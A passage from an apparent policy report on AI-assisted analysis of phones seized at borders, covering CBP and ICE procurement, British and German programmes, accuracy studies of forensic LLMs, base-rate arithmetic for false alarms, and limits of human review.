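CBP also gave the example of detecting that "a 'red tricycle' appears in different videos acquired from different data sets". It didn't explain the purpose, but in a child abuse investigation, a distinctive object can suggest that two videos come from the same house. Software can make that match only if it can search both videos, so CBP would have to keep data from separate extractions and search it together. CBP had taken a step towards this years earlier. Records that Khabbaz describes show that from March 2019 its forensic software included technology to centralise information from advanced searches.

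In a third example, about encrypted chat, CBP wanted to know which devices and apps were likely to block its officers, such as a new chat system that would need new tools to open. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises the request more broadly, as a wish to access chats in encrypted apps.

Only the fourth example mentions AI. CBP wanted to analyse a large set of text messages "from many different uses", presumably a misprint for "users", to find patterns for "intel generation". An officer who searches a single phone usually wants to learn about its owner, but software that looks for patterns across many people's messages can reveal information about everyone who wrote to them, including people who have never crossed a border.

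CBP wanted a product already in operation because it saw "insufficient time for extensive system development". In its request, it asked vendors which police forces used their software, what it cost, how upgrades worked and who would own the source code if the company went bankrupt. It did not ask how often the software was wrong or require any accuracy test results, though it could still do so in a later statement of work.

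### What CBP bought afterwards

CBP planned to call for suppliers between January and March 2026 and to award a contract between April and June. It described these dates as "notional" and did not commit to buying anything. GovernmentContracts.us' *CBP 70B06C25RFI00137 Digital Forensics (DF) Analytics* (2025) shows that the request was reposted on 1 July 2025, with the reply deadline extended by a week.

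It is still unclear whether the request led to a contract. CBP has bought forensic software at least three times since then, but none of the three award records mentions the request or AI. A contract could also be listed under another title in the federal procurement databases, SAM.gov and USAspending.

On 15 September 2025, CBP made the purchase that sounds most like the request. It awarded $926,969 to Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, for a year's use of software to collect, store, manage and analyse forensic data, according to SAM Daily's *CBP Enterprise Software* (2025). The contract-listing site Starbridge identifies the product as PenLink PLX Enterprise. The purchase is unlikely to have resulted from the request, because CBP made it months before it planned to call for suppliers. It may well be a renewal or expansion of an older system, since Khabbaz reported that CBP was a Pen-Link customer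 by 2022. CBP bought the software for the Border Patrol, which works between official crossings and at inland checkpoints, so it may have little to do with phones taken at airports.

Later that month CBP ordered equipment and 16 licences for Cellebrite's Inseyets software in a deal worth up to $2,064,830 over three years. HigherGov's *70B02C25P00000442* (2025) shows that CBP initially committed only about $483,000. In its justification for buying from Cellebrite without competition, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP notice of intent to award contract to Cellebrite*, CBP said a single licence covers functions including unlocking, extraction, decoding, examination and reporting. Most of these functions involve getting data out of a phone and making it readable.

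The third purchase is the closest in time to the planned award. On 3 August 2026, CBP spent $1,327,390 on forensic software licences, hardware and training, according to GovContractFinder's *CBP Digital Forensic Software Licenses* (2026). The public notice replaces the vendor's name with Xs. CBP justified the lack of competition by saying that only one supplier could meet its needs. That would be a surprising result if the purchase came out of the survey of "the full range of available options", though market research does sometimes lead to a single supplier. The notice is too brief to show whether CBP bought a new AI product or renewed something it already had.

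CBP also continues to buy tools for getting into phones. On 18 August 2026 it invited bids for a licence for GrayKey, which extracts data from locked phones (GovContractFinder, *GrayKey License*, 2026).

CBP's many contracts with Cellebrite suggest that it may already use AI on phones. WIRED counted eight in 2025, due to end between July 2025 and April 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. At least one CBP examiner has probably used Cellebrite's image sorting, but this is a guess based on what the company sells. Even if it is correct, it doesn't establish how many ports have the software or whether officers act on the results.

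### The Homeland Security inventory

American agencies must publish lists of the AI they use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP and ICE, released its latest list on 28 January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had added 25 uses since the previous summer, including one to review "mobile device data relevant to investigations". Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* also describes an ICE entry on mobile device forensics in investigations.

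A third account, Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), lists "Smartphone Information Forensics Triage" among systems "at various levels of deployment" but doesn't name the agency behind it. It may be the same ICE entry under its formal title. If it belongs to CBP instead, it would be the strongest evidence so far that AI sorts the contents of phones taken at the border. CBP reported 83 uses of AI and ICE 51, but these totals don't show which agency runs the system, because many of the uses involve face recognition or other tasks unrelated to phone searches.

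Even if only ICE has such a tool, it could be used on travellers' phones, because CBP sometimes passes a phone or a copy of its data to Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE. The press accounts of the inventory don't show whether ICE has used AI on phones it received this way.

An agency's absence from the inventory wouldn't prove much either. In February 2025, the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially omitted 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system, Nextgov reported. DHS also has some freedom in classifying the uses it lists. Police uses of AI are presumed to be "high-impact", which brings extra safeguards, but officials can decide that a particular tool doesn't qualify. They did so for 46 uses in the new inventory, usually because the tool supported a decision but wasn't its main basis, according to FedScoop. An agency could describe phone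 triage the same way, even though an officer who reads only the messages the software selects relies on it heavily.

### ICE's Cellebrite contract

ICE spends far more on phone forensics than CBP is known to spend. On 6 May 2026, DHS published *Cellebrite* (2026), a forecast of a new five-year contract for the company's hardware and software. According to FedScoop's *DHS units to re-up contract with controversial mobile device data extractor*, the forecast describes Cellebrite's tool as the most widely used forensic tool in ICE's Homeland Security Investigations and caps the contract at $100 million.

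By September the contract was in place. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, reported a value of $96 million, up 170% from ICE's $35.5 million deal in 2019. ICE had used nearly all of the earlier money and paid Cellebrite another $11.1 million during negotiations. ICE places orders under the new contract as needed, so it may not spend the full amount. The contract's stated purpose is criminal investigations into "non-cooperative subjects", and the published descriptions mention extracting data but not analysing it with AI.

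In May 2026, after an 18-month process, Cellebrite met FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services. This approval may matter more for the use of AI than the size of the contract, because federal agencies generally can't put sensitive data into a cloud product without it. FedScoop doesn't list which products the approval covers, so it is unclear whether it includes Genesis, Cellebrite's chatbot for investigators.

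Cellebrite told FedScoop that police use its technology "after an event has occurred", not for surveillance. That description fits a murder inquiry, but a border search made without suspicion fits it poorly because there may have been no event.

### Manston and the British ports

Manston, in Kent, is a centre where the Home Office processes people who have crossed the Channel in small boats. In the first full week of January 2026, officers there began using a new power to take phones and SIM cards from migrants without arresting them. *New powers to seize migrant phones at processing centre spark debate* (Tipper, 2026) reported that the officers had "access to specific technology on-site" and that the authorities wanted to disrupt smuggling networks by analysing data from the devices.

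Tipper's description doesn't identify a manufacturer or product, so the technology could be a kiosk that only copies phones, or it could include software that translates messages and links contacts. The word "analysing" doesn't imply AI either, since an officer who compares two call logs in a spreadsheet is also analysing them.

The government's announcement of the power is no more specific. *Major new act to disrupt smuggling gangs*, published on 2 December 2025, promises "easier and faster access" to migrants' phone data and describes the intelligence officers hope to gain, but doesn't name any equipment or mention AI. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement criminal and financial investigations* guidance, updated on 27 February 2026, covers how investigators in criminal cases seize devices and extract and keep data. The existence of these rules doesn't show what software the Home Office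 runs on the copied data.

The best documented automated check on phones at the British border is a 15-second scan for child sexual abuse material, which may use digital fingerprint matching rather than AI.

It is unclear whether counter-terrorism police run AI on their Schedule 7 downloads. The MSAB slides about Heathrow's central repository are evidence that the police store the downloads. A central repository would make AI analysis easier, but the police could also just search it by phone number. A tender that specifies AI functions, or an entry in the government's public register of algorithmic tools, would be much better evidence of AI use.

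### Canada and the vendors' customers

Canada's border agency paid Magnet Forensics C$842,338 for software licences and maintenance from June 2025 to May 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*. The record doesn't name the product, and Magnet sells both conventional forensic software and AI tools, so the purchase may not have included AI.

Customer lists are even less informative. FedScoop reported that Cellebrite has around 7,000 customers, ranging from federal agencies to private companies. A border agency's name on such a list shows only that it has bought something from Cellebrite, which could be a cable kit for extracting data or a full set of AI tools.

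## How accurate is automated analysis of phone data?

When CBP surveyed the market for analysis software in 2025, it didn't ask vendors how often their products were wrong. Researchers have tested several steps in the analysis, with results ranging from nearly perfect to poor. They used practice phones, messages from criminal cases or computer-security records, but no phones taken from travellers at a border. Their tests therefore show where errors arise, but not how many a border agency should expect.

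Most of the tests measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of what it should have found that it did find. A program that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

### Extraction and decoding

Before any AI reads a phone's messages, one tool has to copy them and another has to decode them. NIST, the American standards institute, tests forensic tools for both jobs, and practitioners treat its procedures as the standard. But Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDFBench 1.0*, point out that NIST typically publishes descriptions instead of scores, which makes tools hard to compare. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) summarises an older set of government tests, which graded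 each kind of data as a success, a partial success or a failure. The reason for a failure wasn't always clear. Encryption might have blocked the tool, but often the tool seemed to have reached the data but not displayed it clearly.

Wickramasekara and colleagues turned five of NIST's test suites into an automatic scoring system with 10,968 scenarios, including text search and the recovery of deleted database rows. For many of the tests, they gave the system NIST's own answers, so the perfect scores in their paper mostly confirm that it marks answers correctly. The scores don't show how often a commercial phone tool loses a message.

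Khatiwala, Xu and colleagues (2026) give better figures for decoding in *A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases*. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, pick out phone numbers, times, messages and other items from app databases on five public practice phones. Three experienced examiners checked the answer key. The model scored an F1 of 0.967 when each database row came with its column names and its location on the phone. With only the bare values it scored 0.728, mostly because it missed items. It found 95% of the timestamps with the column names and locations, and 43% without them. Nearly all the timestamps it found were exact to the second.

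About 98% of the rows came from WhatsApp, though. On two phones where the researchers used the built-in messaging and contacts apps, a few other built-in apps and TikTok, the F1 score fell to 0.704 even with the labels. Part of that drop comes from the marking, because the examiners had recorded 11 text messages in the coded form in which the iPhone stores them, and the model got no credit for returning them in readable form. But the model also made real errors, missing 41 of the 116 timestamps on that iPhone.

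A quick filter had also removed 52,474 of the 82,892 rows before the model analyzed them, so the model's recall figure doesn't account for anything useful in those rows. The researchers did not compare their system with a commercial tool.

Some mistakes would do more harm at a border than others. Without column names, the model turned 207 WhatsApp identifiers into phone numbers with wrong digits. A watchlist check on a wrong number can miss the right person or flag a stranger. The labels fixed that error but introduced another. On 317 rows, the model gave "iOS 17" as the name of an app because the researchers' label for the phone contained those words.

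### Matching and classifying pictures

None of the five test suites in *AutoDFBench 1.0* covers matching files against lists of known images or using classifiers to sort unknown pictures. Both tasks need a very low error rate, because a phone holds so many pictures that even a small rate would produce many mistakes.

Cellebrite reports an average of 32,000 images per device in investigations. If software that looks for altered copies makes one false match per 100,000 images, about 27% of innocent phones with that many images will have at least one. If a classifier wrongly files 1% of the pictures under "weapons", the folder will hold 320 pictures that show no weapon. A detective sorting a gun dealer's phone can tolerate that, but an airport officer searching a tourist's phone may not have time to check the folder properly.

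With exact matching, false positives come from the list instead, if somebody catalogued an innocent picture by mistake.

The choice of test pictures also matters a great deal. A classifier can do well on a set in which half the pictures show guns and still perform badly on a real camera roll, where almost none do. A useful test would use whole camera rolls from ordinary people, including screenshots, blurred shots and pictures compressed by messaging apps.

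### Voice messages, translation and informal writing

Errors in transcription and translation multiply. If a transcript keeps the meaning of nine voice messages in ten, and the translation does the same for nine transcripts in ten, only about 81% of the messages reach the officer with their meaning intact. (These rates are invented, and real ones vary with the language and the recording.)

*Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that transcribes WhatsApp voice messages and makes them searchable. The researchers tried it on data from real investigations, and prosecutors liked it. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many words the transcripts got wrong.

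Software can also put messages in minority languages at a disadvantage even when it translates them correctly. If a system ranks non-English chats low, a relevant Arabic message would appear far down the results. A border officer may stop after the first page and never see it.

The right way to classify a short, informal message can be hard to establish. *Script Gap* (2025) tests LLMs on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health service, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, some of them typed in Latin letters. People labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. A second, independent labelling of 200 messages agreed with the first on 87.5% of them. Telling a threat from a joke is surely harder than telling whether a pregnant woman needs a doctor, so people would probably agree less often. A score of 99% on such a task would mostly show that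 the software had learned one labeller's habits.

The third label would also be useful in border tools. If software can only label messages suspicious or harmless, its label for an ambiguous message such as "bring the thing tomorrow" will be a guess.

### Coded and extremist language

The test closest to seized phones used more than 140,000 messages that Korean police provided from drug cases. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all since superseded by newer models, and found that LLMs can effectively distinguish real criminal talk from metaphorical uses of the same words, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, July 09 2025* (2025). Neither that summary nor Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 17 2025* (2025) gives the scores. "Ice" means methamphetamine far more often in drug cases than on a tourist's phone, so a model that tends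 to choose the criminal meaning would score better on the Korean data than at an airport.

Korean prosecutors used AI to analyze more than one million KakaoTalk messages between suspects in a case about copied software, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Awards Special Performance Prize to Investigation Team*. Nobody had written "let's copy it", but the AI picked out a message in which someone wondered whether to "at least change the colors". The prosecutors obtained several pieces of evidence that the police had missed. The case is good evidence that AI can find messages that keyword searches miss. But the prosecutors already had suspects and knew what the crime was, and a prize-winning case can't show how often the same method fails.

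*A Feasibility Experiment on the Application of Predictive Coding* (2025) gives accuracy figures for workplace chats. It tests an older technique, in which a classifier learns from conversations that people have already marked as relevant or not. The researchers grouped messages by conversation and day, because a single message rarely means much alone. At the setting where the classifier found 80% of the relevant conversations, between about 61% and 74% of the conversations it returned were relevant, depending on the method and the amount of training data.

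LLMs that sort computer-security data show how widely the balance can vary:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) | Choose which articles about security threats deserve attention | Recall often above 90%, precision typically below 40% |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) | Decide which security alerts are real attacks | The best of five approaches dismissed 40.4% of the attack-related alerts |
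| *LEGION* (2026) | Investigate an attack hidden among ordinary records | Recall of findings 91–96%; precision for specific traces of the attacker, 61–72% |

Because security logs differ from chats, these rates won't apply to phones. But phone tools involve the same tradeoff between missing real cases and flagging harmless ones, and a vendor can report an excellent rate for either error by letting the other get worse.

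Judging what sort of person wrote a message is harder still. *PRISON* (2025) includes a test of whether LLMs can spot traits such as lying and psychological manipulation. The models were right 46% of the time overall, and the best, GPT-4o, was right 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but an officer might ask a newer one to do a similar task, so newer models need to be tested on it before anyone relies on their answers.

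None of these experiments measured extremist language on travellers' phones. A fair test would need messages from supporters of violent groups and from the many people who quote, mock, study or report on them, since a journalist's phone may well contain more propaganda than a recruit's.

### What LLMs leave out and make up

In *DFIR-Metric*, Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) gave 14 LLMs a broad forensic exam. GPT-4.1 answered 92.75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but solved all three versions of a practical puzzle only 28% of the time. It never skipped a puzzle, and gave 103 wrong answers out of 150. When nine models had to write programs that search a disk for a given piece of text, the best score was five correct programs out of about 500. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models couldn't run code while they worked on the puzzles, whereas current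 agents can run a program, see that it fails and fix it. The gap between knowing about forensics and doing it may have narrowed a great deal since.

Questions about real conversations are closer to what officers would ask. *DF-graph* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links messages by sender, time and meaning before GPT-4o answers questions about them. The researchers tested it on real cases, public data and a chat version of *Crime and Punishment*. It outperformed three simpler systems, but only 57% of its answers exactly matched the expected wording. This is a strict measure because it counts correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently. Eight forensic experts who compared the systems preferred the new one.

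Newer models still have trouble when the evidence is hard to find. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares flagship models from six laboratories on the same kind of questions, with the evidence either in plain view or buried. All six were less accurate when the evidence was buried, with scores ranging from 67.5% to 80.5%, compared with 82.9% to 89.4% when it was in plain view. Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. The test didn't use phone data, but the buried condition is closer to a phone search, because almost everything on a phone is irrelevant to almost any question an officer might ask.

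LLMs also invent things, as three models did when Das and colleagues had them write reports on two phones. For the first phone, all three models found every one of the 27 facts that the researchers had listed as belonging in a report, but their references were less reliable. Gemini cited valid evidence for 89% of the claims that needed it, Qwen for 77% and Llama for none.

In 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio*, a civil liberties expert objects that users often can't trace an AI's conclusion to its source. The source links that vendors attach answer this objection only if they are more reliable than the references above were.

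The second phone is more relevant to border searches. The researchers had decided in advance that nothing in its data justified a reportable finding, but the models still wrote 65 claims. Seventeen had no factual content. Of the other 48, the data did not support 38 and contradicted one. Mostly, the models had turned technical records, such as file names and timestamps, into statements about what someone had done.

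The test used only two phones, and its models included a very small version of Llama and a lightweight Gemini, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. It was also a deliberate stress test. Still, most travellers' phones presumably hold nothing an officer is looking for, and few evaluations measure what a model writes when there is nothing to report.

### The vendors' claims

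Vendors talk mostly about speed. Cellebrite claims that in an Australian counter-terrorism case, its chatbot Genesis found evidence of a planned attack in three minutes, and that a human analyst would have needed two to three weeks. According to Computer Weekly, the Brazoria County Sheriff's Office in Texas, which piloted Guardian Investigate, said in a testimonial for Cellebrite that the tool summarised a phone with 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time investigators would take. The article gives no error rate for either case.

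Both stories may well be true. But outsiders can't judge accuracy from the Australian one without knowing what the investigators already suspected, what they asked Genesis, and how many other leads it produced. If they already knew that a plot existed, their search was much easier than a suspicionless one at an airport. Measuring false positives would require asking Genesis the same questions about a few hundred phones with no evidence of a plot and counting how often it reports one.

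The Texas claim needs a different check, in which somebody reads the messages without seeing the summary, writes down what an investigator ought to know, and compares those notes with the summary. At five seconds a message, reading 200,000 messages would take about 278 hours, or about seven 40-hour weeks. A random sample would be more realistic, but it could easily miss a single important message.

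Forensic science expects any analytical method used in legal proceedings to be validated and to have measured error rates, as *Human‐supervised LLM triage of pig butchering complaints* notes in a discussion of LLMs that extract details from fraud reports. A tool that only helps an officer decide whom to question further may never have to meet that standard.

Peter Sommer, a forensic expert, advises anyone who uses AI in forensic work to check the results by hand against the original data. In Cellebrite's own marketing, *Can You Use ChatGPT or Claude to Analyze UFDR Data* similarly says that AI "can't replace examiner judgment".

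### Why rare material produces mostly false alarms

If few of the phones searched hold what a tool is meant to find, most of the people it flags will be innocent, even if the tool is very accurate.

Suppose officers search 10,000 phones with an AI tool, and 1 in 1,000 holds the material they want. The tool flags 95% of the phones that hold the material (its sensitivity, or recall) and 2% of the phones that don't. Both rates would be good for software that has to interpret messages.

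| | 1 phone in 1,000 holds the material | 1 phone in 10 holds the material |
|---|---|---|
| Phones with the material | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 9.5 | 950 |
| Innocent phones flagged | about 200 | 180 |
| All flagged phones | about 209 | 1,130 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 4.5% | about 84% |
| Phones with the material that the tool misses | 0.5 | 50 |

The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then:

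positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same tool's flags are right about 4.5% of the time in one column and 84% in the other, and only the base rate differs. This is a practical argument, separate from privacy, for requiring suspicion before a search. However, if officers pick travellers on grounds unrelated to the material, the base rate stays the same and the flags are as unreliable as before.

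Better software would help, but the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

The calculation so far treats each phone as a single test, but many tools classify each message separately. If a tool wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, an innocent phone with 200,000 messages will have about 20 false flags, and practically every innocent phone of that size will have at least one. To keep the share of such phones with any false flag down to 2%, the tool could wrongly flag only about one message in 10 million, assuming its errors are independent. But errors usually cluster on certain people's phones, because someone who calls a friend "the bomb" probably does it often. This leaves more phones with no false flags and a minority with hundreds.

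### What a human check can and can't fix

The usual reply to concerns about accuracy is that a person checks every flag. Cellebrite, for instance, says its tools are designed with a "human in the loop". This reply has merit, because a careful reader can dismiss most obviously wrong flags in seconds.

Suppose that reviewers check the 209 flagged phones in the first column and clear nine out of ten innocent ones, but also wrongly clear one in twenty of those with the material. About 20 innocent phones and 9 with the material remain. The share of correct flags rises from 4.5% to 31%, but most of the people still under suspicion are innocent. If the reviewers trust the software too much and clear only half of the innocent phones, about 100 innocent phones remain and 8% of the flags are correct.

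Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and three co-authors studied a version of it with 23 fingerprint examiners. During their normal casework, the examiners received computer-ranked lists of possible matches, in which the researchers had varied the position of the true match. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. They were trained specialists comparing one fingerprint with another, while an officer reading a translated summary with passengers waiting has less information and less time.

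A confident error can also be hard to spot without expert knowledge. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* warns of automation bias and reports that all five LLMs it tested produced plausible falsehoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook grazes on a dead person's legs and elbow for scalds from hot water, and ruling out scalds required an examination of the tissue. Similarly, a border officer who reads an LLM's account of a Pashto conversation would need a Pashto speaker to check it.

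Careful people sometimes disagree too. Das and colleagues, who were trained in digital forensics, checked every claim in their LLM reports twice, and the labels from the two checks differed for 118 of the 612 claims. They resolved each disagreement by re-examining the evidence with the earlier labels hidden. This procedure is sound, but an officer at an arrivals desk could hardly follow it.

Reviewers who check only what a tool flags cannot catch what it missed. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an analyst who checked only the security alerts that the software kept would have seen no sign of the attacks it dismissed. The researchers add that a system that dismissed every alert would leave analysts with no work but miss every attack. A border agency that judges its software by how few phones officers have to review could reward the same failure.

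Officers without AI miss evidence too. *LLM-based keyword augmentation for title-driven evidence selection* points out that keyword search depends heavily on the investigator's experience and can overlook evidence. A fair test would therefore compare the software with an officer who searches the same phones. Ordinary spot checks wouldn't settle that comparison when the material is rare. In the first column of the example, the tool clears about 9,790 phones, and the expected number of those with relevant material is only 0.5. An agency would learn more by adding test phones with known contents to the queue, most of them without relevant material, and counting what the software and the officers each find.

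## What have border phone searches found?

Agencies usually report the results of phone searches as a list of cases, such as a terrorism conviction or the discovery of child abuse images. These cases show that searches sometimes find something important, but calculating how often requires knowing how many phones officers searched and what the agency counted as a result. The German government has reported outcomes as shares of the phones it evaluated, but no comparable figures exist for Britain or the United States. The most detailed data on automated matching come from a leaked Chinese police database. All these results come from officers or older software, so they show little about how well newer AI models would do.

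### British convictions

The main public list of British cases is in an annual report by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a barrister outside government who examines how police and ministers use terrorism powers. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) traces one arrest and four convictions in 2024 to phones examined at ports under Schedule 7. The person arrested was a 17-year-old at Gatwick whose phone held Islamist extremist material.

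The four convictions were for different things. Farhad Mohammad, whose phone police examined at Stansted in 2018, had sent money to a nephew fighting with an Islamist group in Syria. Zaheed Hossen, stopped at Stansted in 2020 on the way to Turkey, had disseminated terrorist publications. Abdiwahid Mohamed's phone, examined at Heathrow in 2022, led police to hidden social media channels and manuals for 3D-printed guns. Al-Arfat Hassan, whose phone police also examined at Heathrow that year, had instructions for a bomb and a knife attack, and chemicals for making explosives. His is the clearest case of a phone search that may have prevented violence.

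The four convictions involved phones that police examined between 2018 and 2022, so dividing them by the 2,401 people examined at ports in Great Britain in 2024 would not give a meaningful conviction rate. In 2018 alone, police examined 11,876 people. Searches from 2024 may also lead to convictions years from now.

Even if the years matched, nobody outside the police could tell how many phones they copied for each one that led to a conviction. Hall writes that almost everyone examined in 2024 will have had to hand over their phone and PIN, but the government doesn't publish how many phones police downloaded or seized, although it does publish figures on fingerprints and DNA.

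The list of successes is incomplete too. Hall listens out for cases in discussions with police and MI5, but he doesn't count them all. Some results never reach a court. Officers may refer a traveller to Border Force, which can refuse entry, or the Home Secretary may use what they found to exclude a suspect from the country. A search can also clear the phone's owner, which is useful but produces no case to report.

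Hall looks for examinations that produced a new lead and for ones that "firmed up existing information", but doesn't say which kind each of the four convictions involved. This matters to the argument about suspicionless searches because, if police already had good grounds to suspect the four men, they could have searched the phones under a rule that required reasonable suspicion. Hall considers the power to search without suspicion justified. The cases support the claim that phones at ports can hold valuable evidence, but they don't establish that police needed this power to get it.

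### American searches without outcomes

In 2017, CBP said its device searches had produced evidence useful against terrorism, child pornography, export and intellectual property violations, and visa fraud, but it gave no numbers for any of them. The Washington Times (2017) reported that officials could not say how many searches involved potential terrorist activity.

Congress had already asked for better information. A law enacted in 2016 requires the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to report how often CBP passes information from searched devices to other federal agencies, and whether this leads to a prosecution or conviction. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Continues to Experience Challenges Managing Searches of Electronic Devices* (2021) could not do so, because CBP's Office of Field Operations, which runs the ports of entry, didn't track it. The audit's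 figures are as follows, with percentages of all searches added:

| | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Device searches | 33,062 | 40,610 |
| Of which advanced | 3,756 | 4,684 |
| Devices detained | 555 (1.7%) | 1,037 (2.6%) |
| Devices referred to another agency | 189 (0.6%) | 193 (0.5%) |
| Information passed to another agency, and any prosecution or conviction | Not tracked | Not tracked |

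Neither percentage is a success rate. Detention gives officers more time, so a rise could just mean phones take longer to copy. A referral suggests an officer saw something worth pursuing, but the other agency may have found nothing. The referral count also omits cases where officers passed on copied information without sending the device.

The audit's figures don't include seizures or refusals of entry, and no official figure appears to exist for how often a device search leads to either, or to a prosecution. The gap is especially large for refusals because they may be a common result. In *CBP Searched a Record Number of Phones at the US Border*, a WIRED article reprinted by Reader Supported News, a CBP spokesperson said officers look for, among other things, information about whether a visitor is admissible. If CBP turned a visitor away over a few messages about paid work, the agency would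 count the search as a success, but the case would never appear in court statistics.

CBP told the auditors that the searches had direct costs of $489,715 in fiscal 2019, or about $12 a search. This covered only equipment, licences and travel for audits, not officers' time. The inspector general's first audit, DHS Office of Inspector General (2018), had already found CBP's performance measures deficient. It covered a period in which CBP searched about 47,400 devices. By May 2021, CBP had fully carried out only one of the audit's five recommendations.

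### Germany's asylum phone programme

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) reads asylum seekers' phones to check who they are and where they come from. A July 2017 law requires applicants without a valid passport or substitute to hand over devices that could help establish this, according to the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021). Humanistische Union's *Ineffektiv, aber nicht ohne Wirkung* gives the example that the office might check whether someone comes from Syria or only claims to in the hope of a better chance of staying.

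The programme was part of a wider adoption of technology at an office whose decisions often failed in court. Scheel, a sociologist at Leuphana University who has studied the office, said in Tagesspiegel Background's *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025) that technology was supposed to fix the poor quality of its decisions and make everything look high-tech. Scheel was most critical of phone reading because it is the most invasive of the office's automated tools.

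The office needs no specific reason to think that an applicant is lying. In 2018, 54.2% of first-time applicants had no valid passport, substitute or identity card, according to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Digitalisierung von Migrationskontrolle* (2019). Some had lost their papers on the way or had them taken by smugglers, and some came from countries where few people have a passport. Missing papers are also weak evidence that a claim is false. In 2024, 49.9% of applicants had no recognised papers, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). Of those whose cases the office decided on their merits, 52.2% received protection.

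Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a Berlin law firm, describes the procedure in a submission to the federal data protection commissioner on behalf of an asylum seeker. An MSAB kiosk copies all the data on the phone. Software then produces a report on clues to the person's origin, such as the languages used in messages, location data, records of communications and user names. The office stores the report unread in a "data vault". If the official deciding the claim asks for it, a fully qualified lawyer on the office's staff checks it and decides whether to release it. The official may then question the applicant about it and use it in the decision.

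In the first half of 2023, 73.2% of these evaluations gave the office no usable result, according to government answers to parliament that the firm cites. Over the years, about 2–3% contradicted what the applicant had said. The submission doesn't give the share that confirmed the applicant's account. If the contradiction rate was similar in that half-year and both percentages are shares of the same total, roughly a quarter of evaluations supported the applicant, or about ten for every one that contradicted them.

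Jentsch Rechtsanwälte, which wants the programme banned, presents these results as a failure. A supporter could reply that a confirmation helps a genuine refugee who has no papers, and that the prospect of a phone check may discourage false claims, an effect the figures wouldn't show. But the office has to copy a lot of phone data to get these benefits, and it can sometimes settle the question by asking the applicant or testing how they speak.

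The 2–3% is also not a rate of proven lies. The firm lists several ways the software can mislead. Location data may come from photographs somebody else sent, and language recognition is unreliable for Arabic dialects and for Arabic typed in Latin letters. Some phones are too old for the software to read, and others hold too few messages. An applicant from Aleppo who spent two years in Turkey on the way to Germany may have a phone full of Turkish contacts and places. The firm adds that courts have no way to check how the software reached its conclusions.

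### The German court ruling and the new law

Biselli reported in *Geflüchtete klagen gegen das Auslesen ihrer Handys* that three asylum seekers sued in Berlin, Hannover and Stuttgart over the practice, with the civil liberties group's support. One case reached the Federal Administrative Court. The office had demanded the claimant's access codes in May 2019, a month before it interviewed her about why she had fled.

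On 16 February 2023, the court ruled in her favour. The law allowed the office to evaluate a phone only if it couldn't achieve its purpose by milder means. The office had treated copying as a preliminary step, but the court held that copying was part of the evaluation and itself a serious intrusion. The office therefore had to consider milder means before copying anything, and could not routinely copy phones first and decide later whether it needed the data.

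Parliament changed the law a year later. Since 27 February 2024, reading a phone and evaluating it have been separate steps under the statute, and the office must try milder means before evaluating a phone but not before reading it. The office may read the phone whenever an applicant has no valid passport, passport substitute or other suitable proof of identity. In its explanation of the bill, the government said that early reading of phones would remain possible. Jentsch Rechtsanwälte calls this an attempt to get around the court, and argues that the office can now store data for long periods in case it needs them.

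In a 2025 letter to the complainant, the data protection commissioner proposed to reprimand the office for reading that person's phone when milder means were available, but did not accept that the law itself breached EU data protection rules. Jentsch Rechtsanwälte replied that the law did breach them, partly because the EU's highest court had ruled in October 2024 that a court or independent body should normally approve serious intrusions into phones beforehand. A qualified lawyer employed by the office is not independent of it.

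German courts still allow phone readouts when authorities have no alternative left. In *Klage gegen behördlich angeordnete Herausgabe sowie Auslesung und Auswertung eines Mobiltelefons* (2026), the Bavarian administrative court VG Bayreuth upheld an order to hand over a phone under a parallel power in residence law. The person's identity had been unclear for decades, and the authorities had run out of less intrusive means.

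The 73.2% figure predates the 2024 law, so it can't show how the programme performs now. Because the office may now copy phones that nobody ever evaluates, a fair measure of its yield would have to count copies as well as evaluations.

### The Urumqi file list

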